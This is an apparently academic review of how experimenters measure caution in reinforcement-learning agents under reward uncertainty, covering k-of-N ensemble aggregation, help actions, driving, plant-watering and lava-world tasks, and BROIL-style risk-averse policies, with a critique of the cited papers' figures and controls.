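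A test of caution needs situations where asking is the wrong choice. *Learning When Not to Learn* includes such a requirement in a related two-action task, where abstaining always pays zero: *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) assumes that acting pays on at least one familiar input, since otherwise the best policy would be to abstain every time. In the image experiments, 10,000 digit pictures that the networks had not trained on fill this role. These are the image-by-image results:

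| Policy | Correct label | Help | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20 | 96.87% | 2.83% | 0.30% |
| 1-of-10 | 97.95% | 1.72% | 0.33% |
| 5-of-10 | 99.07% | 0.41% | 0.52% |
| 10-of-10 | 99.39% | 0.02% | 0.59% |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues report in their main text that the two most conservative policies have help rates below 2%, but their table gives 2.83% for 1-of-20. The difference is small compared with the 89% on clothing, and the conclusion that 1-of-20 mostly labels familiar pictures still holds. In the whole-set regime, every policy labels more than 99.3% of the digits correctly, and almost none of them uses the help action.

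The table also gives a rough estimate of how much reward the agent loses by being cautious. Compared with the averaging control, 1-of-20 makes 0.29 percentage points fewer errors but gives 2.52 points fewer correct answers, so it loses almost nine correct answers for each error it avoids. Asking instead of answering correctly lowers the reward by 0.75, and asking instead of answering wrongly raises it by 0.25, so the agent would have to avoid three errors per lost correct answer to break even. At the measured rate, caution would be worthwhile only if the reward for a wrong label were about −6 instead of 0.

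Mohammedalamen and colleagues also changed the reward for help, which tests whether the agents simply favour the eleventh action whatever it pays. On the novel pictures, conservative agents asked less often when help paid 0.1 and almost always when it paid 0.5. The ranking of the policies stayed the same. On digits, the image-by-image results for 1-of-20 were:

| Reward for help | Correct label | Help | Wrong label |
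|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.83% | 0.00% | 1.17% |
| 0.25 | 96.87% | 2.83% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 92.37% | 7.63% | 0.00% |

Hedging helps explain the results on novel pictures. If the reward for asking for help is 0.5, asking has a higher expected reward than choosing at random among the contending labels when there are more than two of them. At 0.25 there must be more than four, and at 0.1 more than ten, which is more labels than the task has. A low help count at 0.1 may therefore reflect hedging rather than a loss of caution.

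As the help reward rises, 1-of-20's accuracy on the digits it labels improves from 98.8% to 99.7% and then 100%, but the share of all digits it labels correctly falls from 98.8% to 92.4%. The appendix describes accuracy as improving, which is true only of the first measure. The entries for 5-of-10 with a help reward of 0.5 add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is wrong.

### Caution without a help action

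Asking for help is an easy form of caution to learn because one action always pays the same. A programmer could get similar behaviour by building a detector for unfamiliar pictures and connecting it to the help action. The next task removes that action and leaves only the ten digit labels. If a is the chosen label, from 0 to 9, the reward is:

- a + 1 if the label is correct
- −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong

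Answering 0 earns 1 if correct and loses 0.22 if wrong, while answering 9 earns 10 or loses 1.22. Always giving the same label to an even mix of digits earns an average of −0.1, whichever label it is. An agent that cannot tell which digit it is seeing therefore can't improve its average reward by choosing one label over another, but it can limit its losses by choosing a low one.

Suppose half the networks treat a picture as a 0 and the other half treat it as a 9. Under mean aggregation, answering 9 is worth about 4.4 and answering 0 about 0.4, so the averaging control always answers 9, which loses 1.22 if the picture is a 0. An agent that answers 0 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise gets an expected reward of about 0.8 whichever half is right. Caution in this task means moving most of the probability to labels that lose little when wrong, and the experimenters measured it by the average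 label each policy chose.

On clothing, 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 chose lower labels than the averaging control and the baseline in both regimes, and 5-of-10 fell between 1-of-20 and the control. On letters, the differences were smaller in the whole-set regime, but the order was the same. For example, the single-estimate policies answered 8 on about 40% of Es and 9 on about 20%, while 1-of-20, applied image by image, answered 0 on about 40% of them and 8 and 9 on only about 10% each.

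A detector that triggers a help action can't explain this, because the task has no help action. A general preference for low numbers can't explain it either, because Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that all the policies still labelled nearly all the digit test pictures correctly. During training, the experimenters weighted prediction errors for label a by 1/(a + 1)². Without a correction like this, the large rewards for high labels would dominate training. But the weighting also allows larger absolute errors for high labels, so it may add to the disagreement that drives a conservative agent away from them. Repeating the task with other weights would show how much of the effect depends on this one.

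### Help that is only sometimes available

An agent might still have learned a simple rule of taking the help action whenever the picture looks strange. To test for this, the experimenters restored the help action to the task with unequal stakes and added a signal showing whether help was available. When the signal was on, the help action earned a reward of 0.05, more than any wrong label and less than any right one. When it was off, the help action incurred a penalty of 11/9, the same as for wrongly answering 9, which was the most heavily penalized mistake in the task.

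On novel pictures, the policies with k below N asked for help much more often than the averaging control and the baseline when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and shifted to lower labels. For example, in the image-by-image regime, 1-of-20 asked on about 90% of pictures of the letter E when help was available. When help was unavailable, it asked on none and answered 0 on about 40%. The pictures were the same in both conditions, so their novelty alone cannot explain the choice, and the agent had learned when asking was worth it. Raising the reward for available help from 0.02 to 0.2 also made agents ask more often.

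The results on familiar digits are less encouraging. Counted image by image, 1-of-20 labelled 84.1% of digits correctly and asked about 10.4% when help was available. When help was unavailable, it labelled 88.5% correctly and the other 11.5% wrongly. The averaging control was right on 99.3% in both conditions, so the most conservative agent made more than 16 times as many mistakes when it couldn't ask. Some of these mistakes may be hedges towards labels with smaller penalties, even though the training data covered these situations well. The milder 5-of-10 setting avoided most of this loss of accuracy, labelling about 99% of digits correctly in both conditions.

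The published comparison with the baseline on these digits is unusable. Mohammedalamen and colleagues list the baseline as 89.43% correct with help available and 94.96% without it, with help rates of 1.16% and 0.23%. The same four figures appear in the results of a different experiment, where they belong to networks trained on 1% and 10% of the digits. The 2021 version of their paper already contained this repetition. It affects both regimes but not the comparison with 10-of-10.

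### Less training data

The last image experiment tests whether the agents learn to be cautious or whether the algorithm simply pushes them to ask for help when they are ignorant. If the algorithm does this, agents that have seen fewer digits should ask more often. The experimenters returned to the basic task and trained new ensembles on 600, 6,000 or 60,000 pictures, which is 1%, 10% or 100% of the training set. The networks made more passes through the smaller sets so that each processed six million pictures, which means a shortage of training time can't explain the results.

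The training rewards also included random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without this noise, a single example would reveal the exact reward for help. A network instead has to learn from many examples that the expected reward for help is the same for every picture.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues reported that lowering k/N no longer made agents cautious with 1% of the data. With 10%, it did again, and the relationship was stronger than with the full set. The failure at 1% matches the theoretical prediction. It also means that the agents with the least information were among the least cautious, the opposite of what a designer would want.

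Training on only 1% of the data (600 pictures) greatly weakened the caution of 1-of-20 but did not remove it. Averaging the reported frequencies across letters gives an image-by-image help rate of about 25% with 1% of the data, 72% with 10% and 67% with all of it. The single-estimate baseline trained on the same 600 pictures had a rate of roughly 8%.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute the failure to too little data for the networks to learn that help gives a small, consistent reward. The amount of noise can't fully explain the failure, because a program that estimated one constant from 600 noisy rewards would typically miss 0.25 by only about 0.004. A network, however, can predict a different reward for help on each picture, and with 10,000 passes through 600 pictures it can fit the noise on each one. The image experiments also used no weight decay, the usual explicit penalty on large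 weights, so only the training procedure favoured the simpler solution. Stronger pressure towards small weights might therefore restore caution with less data, though the experiment did not test this.

### Separating averaging from caution

This experiment also measures most clearly what averaging and conservative aggregation each contribute on familiar images. The figures are for the digit test set, and the k-of-N policies' figures come from the image-by-image regime.

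| Training data | Policy | Correct label | Help | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Single-estimate baseline | 89.4% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 10-of-10 | 96.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 1-of-20 | 87.0% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | Single-estimate baseline | 95.0% | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 10-of-10 | 98.7% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1-of-20 | 88.8% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| 100% | Single-estimate baseline | 98.2% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
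| 100% | 10-of-10 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 1-of-20 | 96.6% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

With 1% of the data, the averaging control shows that using many networks raised accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points, from 89.4% to 96.1%, and that the extra weight on low predictions then lowered it by about 9, to 87.0%. An experimenter who compared 1-of-20 only with the baseline would see a net drop of about 2 points and underestimate how much caution lowered accuracy.

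The same mistake can make caution look helpful. In the whole-set regime, 1-of-20 trained on 1% of the data labelled 95.8% of digits correctly, more than 6 points above the baseline. All of that gain came from averaging, since 10-of-10 did slightly better, at 96.1%.

An experimenter can also run the opposite control, which keeps the risk-averse rule but replaces the belief with a single estimate. In a driving task in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), an agent that applied such a rule to single estimates was unsafe while it had little data about a hazard. In the image tasks, this control would be identical to the baseline, because the N reward models would all be copies of one model and the k-of-N rule would have no worse ones to select.

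The wrong-label column shows that, with 1% of the data, 1-of-20 makes twice as many mistakes as the averaging control, even though it asks for help about 20 times as often. Counting only help requests would miss this. When the networks also disagree about the reward for help, the agent has no safe option left. It then probably spreads its choices over several labels, including wrong ones, on digits that the averaging control would have labelled correctly.

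## Counting behaviour in tasks with many steps

In the image tasks, experimenters could measure caution by counting how often the agent took one particular action, because no choice had later consequences. In tasks with many steps, the cautious move depends on what came before and what may come next. For example, braking can be cautious at high speed but pointless at low speed, and it has to happen before the danger arrives. Experimenters therefore measure behaviour over the whole task, such as the agent's speed, how often it collides or how often it enters a hazard.

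### Obstacles in the road

Mohammedalamen and colleagues built a small driving simulation with a two-lane road and a ditch on each side. The agent can see two spaces ahead, but its car can move up to three spaces at a time, so at top speed it can hit an obstacle that was out of sight when it chose its move. On each move the agent can accelerate, brake, cruise, or change lanes to the left or right. Accelerating and braking change the speed by one unit, starting with the next move. Changing lanes costs one space of forward progress, and a stopped car can't do it. The rewards are:

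- +1 for each space the car moves forward
- −2 for each ditch space it drives over
- −2 times its speed for driving over an obstacle

Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but can also appear on the road in the test. The experimenters trained 2,000 reward models on every possible move in the training version, so the training data fully covered collisions in the ditches but included none on the road. They then computed policies with N fixed at 20 and k set to 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20. The 20-of-20 setting is the averaging control. They ran each setting five times, reusing the same networks in a different order.

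For each policy, Mohammedalamen and colleagues measured the car's speed, how often it drove over obstacles and how fast it was going when it did. Their averages discount later moves, so about 63% of the weight falls on the first 100 moves. The more conservative policies drove more slowly, hit obstacles less often and hit them at lower speeds. The policies without extra caution almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. Averaging alone did not slow the car down, and this comparison is clean because the averaging control used the same networks as the conservative policies. The researchers show these results in a chart and don't give exact figures.

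All three measures depend partly on the car's speed. New obstacles appear as the car reaches new stretches of road, so a car at speed 1 meets about a third as many per move as a car at speed 3, and any collisions it has happen at speed 1. A policy that drove slowly and never steered around anything would therefore improve on all three measures, and a car that never moved would score perfectly. Collisions per space travelled would better test whether the agent also avoids the obstacles it can see.

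The speed of the conservative policies in the training version would also help distinguish caution from passivity, but Mohammedalamen and colleagues do not report it. The reward models have complete data there, so a cautious agent should drive about as fast as the averaging control, while a merely passive one would still drive slowly.

The convergence bound is too loose to guarantee anything about these policies either. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 rounds, its first term alone is about 45 times the largest possible reward. The experimenters instead rely on the policies' values, which levelled off quickly, as in the image tasks.

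### How the penalty reaches the road

The reward models' training data included no collisions on the road, so it is not obvious why any of the models should predict a penalty for one. The networks receive the scene as four layers, which mark the pavement, the ditch, the car and the obstacles. A network can fit the training data by attaching the penalty to any overlap of car and obstacle, and it then predicts a penalty on the road too. It can fit the data equally well by attaching the penalty only to an overlap of car, obstacle and ditch, which leads it to predict no penalty on the road. Which solution a network reaches can depend on its random starting weights and the order of its training examples.

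In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' explanation of the results, some reward functions in the belief score a road collision like a ditch collision, and the conservative policies give those functions extra weight. They add that the training data clearly show that driving fast on the road earns more, and the average reward function reflects this.

A simplified calculation shows how few models need to apply the penalty before a conservative agent changes lanes. Suppose the car is moving at speed 3 with an obstacle directly ahead and the other lane clear. Changing lanes earns 2. Driving straight on earns 3 without the penalty and −3 with it. If a share p of the models apply the penalty, the mean reward for driving on is 3 − 6p, so the averaging control changes lanes once p exceeds one-sixth. Under 1-of-20, the agent drives on only if there is a high chance that none of the 20 sampled models applies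 the penalty, so it changes lanes once p exceeds about 0.9%.

The driving agent ranks reward models by the return of the whole policy, as in the whole-set regime of the image tasks, but this is less likely to weaken its caution. The networks respond similarly to all obstacles on the road, so a model that penalises one road collision probably penalises most of them.

The explanation is plausible, but the experimenters could test it more directly by counting the networks that predict a penalty on the road. They could also merge the obstacle and ditch layers into one "ditch with obstacle" layer and give road obstacles a new layer. If the explanation is right, fewer networks would then extend the penalty to road obstacles, and the same k-of-N rule would produce less caution. The designers didn't instruct the agent to avoid road obstacles, but they chose a representation that encodes obstacles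 the same way everywhere.

### Plants with no feedback

A driving agent that slows down everywhere is hard to distinguish from a cautious one. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) made the distinction easier by placing familiar and novel objects in the same room. It simulates a robot that waters plants. In a monitored decision process, every action has a reward, but the agent can't always observe it. For example, the plants' owner might give the robot feedback only when at home, although the plants need the same care at other times.

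The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, -1 for watering a wet one and -0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one version, it could observe its rewards only in the left half of the room. It used a single learned reward model to fill in the missing rewards, and it watered plants about equally well in both halves.

The same ability to generalise caused trouble when the experimenters placed cacti in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, but the robot never observed it. It watered the cacti at a similar rate to the ordinary plants, even though they looked different to it.

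In the main test of caution, the monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, so the robot could learn about both. The unmonitored half contained these two kinds and a novel kind. Each plant had three on-off features, with the code 110 for ordinary plants, 011 for cacti and one of five other codes for the novel kind. The experimenters trained 500 reward models on data from the monitored half and compared several policies over 30 random seeds. The table gives the average number of waterings per 100-move episode.

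| Plant | Single model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Novel, code 100 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel, code 111 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The policies almost never watered the other three novel kinds. In their main text, Mohammedalamen and Bowling report that 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 watered the 100 plant 0.20 and 0.19 times as often as the single-model agent. They leave out 10-of-10, the averaging control, which appears in their appendix. Averaging accounts for most of this roughly fivefold reduction, since about 85% of the drop from 4.01 for the single-model agent to 0.75 for 1-of-10 had already occurred under 10-of-10.

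Mean aggregation has no aversion to uncertainty, so the drop under 10-of-10 reflects a different estimate of the reward, even though they describe the averaging control as showing some caution of its own. The drop may also reflect a different planning method. In their other experiments, the single-model agent learned its policy with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run return of each action. If it did so here too, the first two columns differ in both the reward estimate and the planning method.

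The first column is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the single-model agent's average of 4.01 runs from 0.81 to 8.02, which suggests that the agent watered this plant very often under a few random seeds. Watering it on all 100 moves under just one seed would add 3.3 to the average. The published interval for the 1-of-10 ratio, 0.19 to 0.20, does not reflect this uncertainty. The ratio would be about 0.93 if the true single-model average were 0.81, and about 0.09 if it were 8.02.

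The effect of conservative aggregation is smaller but better established. Watering of the 100 plant fell by 39% between 10-of-10 and 1-of-10, and the two intervals (1.10 to 1.37 and 0.69 to 0.80) are far apart. For the 111 plant, averaging made no difference, but 1-of-10 cut watering by about 60%. That reduction is also outside the range of the intervals, although it is only a change from once in 10 episodes to once in 25.

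The ordinary plants help show whether the robot was merely passive, a check that the driving results lack. All three k-of-N policies watered these plants more often than the single-model agent did, which a passive robot would not do. 1-of-10 watered them about 12% less than the averaging control did, so caution did make the robot somewhat less active in familiar situations. The reduction for the novel plants was three to five times as large in percentage terms, as expected if caution mainly affects behaviour in unfamiliar situations. However, the counts include any water given to plants that were already wet, so more watering does not necessarily mean better care.

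### Why one novel plant looked so good

Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the 100 plant attracted so much water because its code is the exact opposite of the cactus code, 011. A simple additive model makes this precise. Suppose a reward model starts from the floor's −0.2 and adds a weight for each feature that is present. To predict +1 for a dry ordinary plant and −1 for a cactus, its weights must be:

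- first feature: 1.2 − m
- middle feature: m
- last feature: −0.8 − m

Every value of m fits the training data perfectly, so the data don't determine m. The predicted reward for watering is 1 − m for the 100 plant and 0.2 − m for the 111 plant. Training often produces small weights, and the smallest weights that fit the data have m at about 0.13. The predictions are then 0.87 for the 100 plant, 0.07 for the 111 plant and negative for the other three. This matches the order in which the single-model agent watered the plants.

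The same formulas suggest why caution had a larger proportional effect on the 111 plant. If the models disagree about m, a value above 0.2 makes watering the 111 plant look harmful, while the 100 plant requires a value above 1. Real networks are not additive, and the formulas cannot explain why averaging had such a large effect on the 100 plant. They do show that novel cases can differ greatly, since the networks had no experience of either plant but the training data gave them much stronger grounds for watering the 100 plant than the 111 plant.

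### Lava the designer forgot

The driving and plant studies follow a design that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used in 2017 for their lava world, in which a robot moves across a grid towards a target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measure the share of runs in which the robot enters at least one lava cell.

Their agent builds its belief differently, without an ensemble of neural networks. It starts from the *proxy reward*, the reward function that the designer actually wrote, and treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted. The central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

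probability of the proxy, given the true reward ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

The number β measures how good the designer is at this task. Because the training map has no lava, reward functions that differ only in their treatment of lava make the proxy equally probable, so seeing the proxy doesn't change the agent's belief about lava. Calculating the agent's belief exactly requires summing over all the proxies the designer could have chosen, so the experimenters tried two approximations. One uses a sample of possible proxies. The other treats the behaviour the proxy produces in training as if the agent had watched an expert demonstrate it β times.

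They compared this agent, which planned for the worst sampled reward function, with a literal agent that simply maximised the proxy. The comparison covered four versions of the task:

- The robot has a separate indicator for lava, but the designer never had a reason to set its weight properly.
- Two sensors agree about every terrain in training, but in the test lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
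- The robot receives 50 raw measurements of each cell, and the designer fits the proxy to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target.
- The robot receives the output of a terrain classifier that has no category for lava.

The risk-averse agent entered lava less often than the literal agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the rates as bars but give no numbers in the text. Results with raw measurements were similar to those with the lava indicator. The classifier version was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The belief was also harder to infer in this version because the classifier had discarded much of the information about how lava differs from other terrain.

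Unlike the driving and plant studies, this one has a true reward that penalises lava, so entering lava is a mistake by definition. But the measure counts one lava cell the same as ten, and a robot that never leaves its starting place gets a perfect score. The published example paths do reach the target, but the measure doesn't record how often that happened. Its baseline level also depends on the map. If lava cells were scattered independently, a ten-cell path chosen without regard to lava would cross some about 40% of the time. Lava in these maps tends to be clustered, which would change that figure.

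The experiment has no mean-aggregation control, so averaging could account for some of the difference in lava entries between the literal and risk-averse agents. In the first two versions, the experimenters chose the proxy at random, so the literal agent sometimes treated lava as attractive. An agent that averaged over a belief centred on zero would have treated lava as roughly neutral, crossing it when convenient but not seeking it out.

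The experimenters also chose their planning method by running a preliminary comparison on the first two versions and picking the variants that performed best. The results for those two versions may therefore overstate how well the method works. The other two versions are a fairer test because they were not used to choose it.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on *Inverse Reward Design*. It describes a risk-averse policy as one whose rewards vary little across the sampled reward functions, and lists worst-case planning as one way to compute it. But low variation and worst-case planning can conflict. An option with a reward between 5 and 10 varies more than one with a reward of always 1, but a worst-case planner would choose it because it is better in every case. If a hazard is both uncertain and bad, an agent following either rule would avoid it, so counting avoided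 hazards cannot show which rule the agent follows.

### Who decides what looks cautious?

Mohammedalamen and colleagues define no reward for the novel version of the driving task and say they assess behaviour there "qualitatively". The measurements of speed and collisions are objective, but treating lower numbers as more cautious is the experimenters' interpretation. That interpretation is safe in their simulation, because no other car can run into a slow one. On a real motorway, a very slow car may be a hazard, but a tester who measured only speed would score it as cautious.

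The judgement is more debatable for the plants. Leaving an unknown plant dry avoids the penalty for watering something like a cactus, but the plant may die if it needs water. Mohammedalamen and Bowling count less watering as more caution, which makes sense if inaction is the safe default. The reward function supports this, since it penalises overwatering but not leaving a plant dry, although an owner might have different priorities.

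In the lava world, the judgement lies in the choice of hazard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that a conservative robot should plan to avoid any kind of cell it has never seen. Since lava is the only unseen terrain in the test, a robot that avoids everything new gets a perfect score. A companion test, based on their pot of gold example, could make the unseen terrain valuable. The risk-averse robot would probably do worse than the literal one whenever the proxy favoured the gold, even though it would handle uncertainty the same way as in the lava test.

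The pattern across settings of k depends less on judgements about what counts as cautious. The driving policies are more cautious at lower k, as theory predicts. Whether or not the behaviour is called cautious, the car drove more slowly when low reward estimates were given more weight. This supports the claim that conservative aggregation caused the change, but does not show whether the change was desirable.

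Another approach is to define the correct behaviour in advance. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, 2025) assume that every reward the agent can never observe has the lowest possible value, and they call the best policy under that assumption *minimax-optimal*. They prove that their algorithm learns such a policy. A tester could then measure how far an agent departs from that policy without deciding case by case what looks careful.

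In one example of the standard, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to an outcome it can never observe. The left path leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent first explores, then assumes the worst about the left path and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

With a fixed definition, the judgement is made earlier. In the room where the robot can observe rewards only on the left, every action on the right, including standing still, would count as having the worst possible reward. The robot should therefore stay out of that half and leave its plants unwatered. Mohammedalamen and Bowling treat the robot's successful watering there as a benefit of generalisation, but by Kazemipour and colleagues' standard it is a failure of caution. The standards differ on whether a familiar-looking plant still counts as familiar when nobody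 is there to give feedback.

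## Comparing returns across many sampled reward functions

Counting actions requires someone to decide which actions look careful. An experimenter can avoid most of that judgement by measuring returns instead, but a policy's return depends on which reward function is true, and a test with only one true reward function may come down to luck. One solution is to score every policy under many reward functions:

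1. Fix the policies, so that no further training takes place.
2. Draw many reward functions from the belief.
3. Compute each policy's expected return under each reward function.
4. Summarise each policy's returns by their mean, the average of the worst 5%, a sorted curve, and the share of reward functions under which the policy beats its rivals.

The third step takes little computation if the environment's responses are known, because the experimenter can reuse a policy's visit counts for every reward function. Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out that this would have saved work in their driving task, where they evaluated each policy separately under all 20 reward functions in every round.

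### The policy-by-reward table

The table applies these steps to Safe and Bold from the earlier example, and to a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between them.

| Policy | Return under the 7 good functions | Return under the 3 bad functions | Mean | Worst 5% | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | −8 | 4.6 | −8 | 70% |
| Coin toss | 6.5 | −2.5 | 3.8 | −2.5 | 0% |
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

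The share of wins is a poor measure of caution because it ignores margins. The coin toss comes second under all ten reward functions, so its share is zero, even though it loses much less than Bold in the bad cases. The share is still worth reporting because it gives the chance that each policy would win in a test with one true reward function.

A *sorted return curve* plots a policy's returns from lowest to highest. Safe's curve is flat at 3, while Bold's starts with three returns of −8 and then jumps to 10. The mean is the average height of the whole curve, and the CVaR is the average height of its left end. Sorting discards which return came from which reward function. Two policies that each earn 10 under half of the functions and 0 under the other half have identical curves, even if one earns 10 exactly where the other earns 0. The share of wins must therefore be computed from the unsorted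 table.

Both averages also depend on the scale of each reward function. Multiplying the rewards in one of the three bad functions by 100 doesn't change which option is better under that function, but it lowers Bold's mean to −74.6 and raises Safe's to 32.7, so even mean aggregation would choose Safe. Brown and colleagues avoid this in their experiment with demonstrations by rescaling the weights of every sampled reward function to the same overall length.

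### Return and baseline regret

An experimenter can fill the table with absolute returns or with each policy's return minus that of a baseline, such as a human demonstrator, under the same reward function. Brown and colleagues call the second measure *baseline regret*, although, unlike with ordinary regret, higher values are better. Subtracting the baseline removes any constant that a reward function adds to every option, so differences in the functions' zero points no longer affect the comparison.

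The choice of baseline can then determine which action a worst-case rule selects. If the baseline is Safe, Bold's margin is −11 in the bad cases, so the rule chooses Safe. If the baseline is Bold, Safe's margin is −7 under the seven good functions, so the rule chooses Bold. A regret-based agent is cautious about departing from its baseline, so how safe it is depends on how safe the baseline is.

The two measures can disagree even when the baseline is sensible. Suppose an agent can reach an exit by a shortcut over one white cell and one red cell, or by a detour over five white cells, and a demonstrator has walked five white cells elsewhere. The agent considers two reward functions:

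| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Return if white costs 1 and red costs 1.2 | −2.2 | −5 |
| Return if white costs 0.1 and red costs 1 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Worst return | −2.2 | −5 |
| Worst margin over the demonstrator | −0.6 | 0 |

The agent takes the shortcut if it maximises its worst return and the detour if it maximises its worst margin. High penalties for white cells reduce the demonstrator's return as much as they reduce the return of an agent on the detour, so they cancel out in the margin, and the penalty for the red cell is the only remaining risk.

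### Repairs and shortcuts

Brown and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test their method, *BROIL*, which chooses the policy that maximises:

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR

The user sets λ between 0, where only the worst cases count, and 1, where the method is mean aggregation. The policy produced at λ = 1 serves as the averaging control.

Their first task concerns factory machines that age in four stages. At each stage the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, which grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and defined the CVaR as the average of the worst 1%, or 20 functions. The averaging control never replaced parts, since doing nothing has a lower expected cost. Policies with lower λ replaced parts some of the time, and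 at λ = 0 the agent always did so for the oldest machines. The averaging control had a much longer tail of bad returns. The paper reports that giving up a little expected return greatly improved the worst cases, though it plots these amounts without giving figures.

The second task is a larger version of the shortcut problem. A single demonstration on a grid stays on white cells and ends at the exit, which suggests that red cells are worse than white ones but not how much worse. The demonstration never enters the top right of the grid, where the quickest way to the exit crosses red cells. The experimenters drew 2,000 reward functions consistent with the demonstration, allowing for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator, and used the worst 5% (100 functions).

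At λ = 0, the version based on absolute return took a shortcut through one red cell, while the version based on regret avoided red cells. The averaging control also took a shortcut. An observer who counted red cells would therefore call only the regret version cautious, even though both versions gave all their weight to the worst cases. The absolute-return version's shortcut protected against the possibility that white cells also carry high penalties. Brown and colleagues warn that their policies may not match human intuitions about safe behaviour.

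They also compared BROIL with two older methods for learning from demonstrations, LPAL and MaxEnt IRL. LPAL plans for the worst reward function, however unlikely it is, while MaxEnt IRL does not account for risk. Both had lower sorted curves than BROIL, but both are also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, which makes the agent act partly at random and sometimes delays its exit. The comparison between λ = 0 and λ = 1 is cleaner because only the weight on bad cases changes.

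### Robots that learn by trial and error

BROIL needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) removed both requirements in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the recorded behaviour under every sampled reward function, and then adjusts the policy to make well-scoring actions more likely. The adjustment gives extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy scores worst. If λ = 0.8 and the worst 5% of reward functions get this extra weight, for example, each of them counts six times as much as any other. Scoring under more reward functions takes extra computation but no extra experience in the environment.

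In three tasks, the experimenters specified the belief themselves:

- **CartPole:** A cart earns its position on a track multiplied by an unknown number, which has seven possible values from −1 to 0.2. Moving left pays on average but loses if the number is 0.2, so the safest place is the centre.
- **Pointmass:** A robot can cross a grey region on its way to a goal. Each step there has a 40% chance of being worth 50, a 30% chance of 40, a 20% chance of 0, a 5% chance of −40 and a 5% chance of −500.
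- **Reacher:** A robot arm can pass through a red region that has an 80% chance of paying 2, a 10% chance of costing 2 and a 10% chance of making no difference.

In the second and third tasks, these chances describe ignorance about a fixed reward, so the robot doesn't face a new lottery at every step. (The published formula for Pointmass has the opposite sign, but the accompanying text treats crossing as worth 5 per step on average.)

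As λ fell, the policies in the first two tasks generally had lower mean returns but better worst cases, and the arm in the third entered the red region less often. In Pointmass, robots with high λ cut straight through the grey region, while those with low λ took a longer path that almost entirely avoided it. Ignoring the difference in path length, crossing would give a higher return under 70% of the reward functions and a lower one under only 10%, so ranking the robots by share of wins would put the one that risks −500 per step first.

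In other tasks, the agents inferred their beliefs from a few human or simulated preferences between demonstrations. TrashBot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border area. The Reacher arm had to reach a target, but an uncertain region that none of its demonstrations had entered sometimes lay in the way. For these tasks the experimenters counted outcomes directly, and the table gives the averages per episode for three methods.

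| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey area | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-estimate baseline (PBRL) | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean aggregation (Bayesian REX) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Conservative aggregation (PG-BROIL) | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The Reacher results match the theory. Every sampled reward function rewarded reaching the target, but the rewards for the uncertain region varied widely, and the region happened to look attractive under both the average and the single estimate. PG-BROIL mostly avoided the region without spending less time at the target, so it was not merely passive.

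The much larger haul in TrashBot is harder to attribute to caution. The average reward function valued being in the white area about as much as picking up rubbish, so the mean-aggregation robot gained little by collecting it. PG-BROIL gave extra weight to functions that penalised staying in the white area. But the single reward estimate also put heavy emphasis on rubbish, and the robot trained on it still collected only 2.6 pieces. Javed and colleagues suspect that its training got stuck on a mediocre policy, so some of the differences in the table may reflect how easy each reward was to optimise.

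In a third task of this kind, the Atari game *Boxing*, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average and no other method scored above 1.7. The two non-conservative methods learned rewards that favored landing punches without accounting for the risk of being hit.

### Winning by construction

Brown and colleagues scored their policies on the same 2,000 sampled reward functions they had used to optimise them, which seriously weakens the comparisons. On those functions, no policy can have a higher mean than the averaging control or a higher CVaR than the policy at λ = 0, because each maximises its own measure by definition. For the same reason, no rival method could have scored beyond BROIL's trade-off curve. A chart showing that the conservative policy has the best worst cases therefore confirms only that the optimiser worked.

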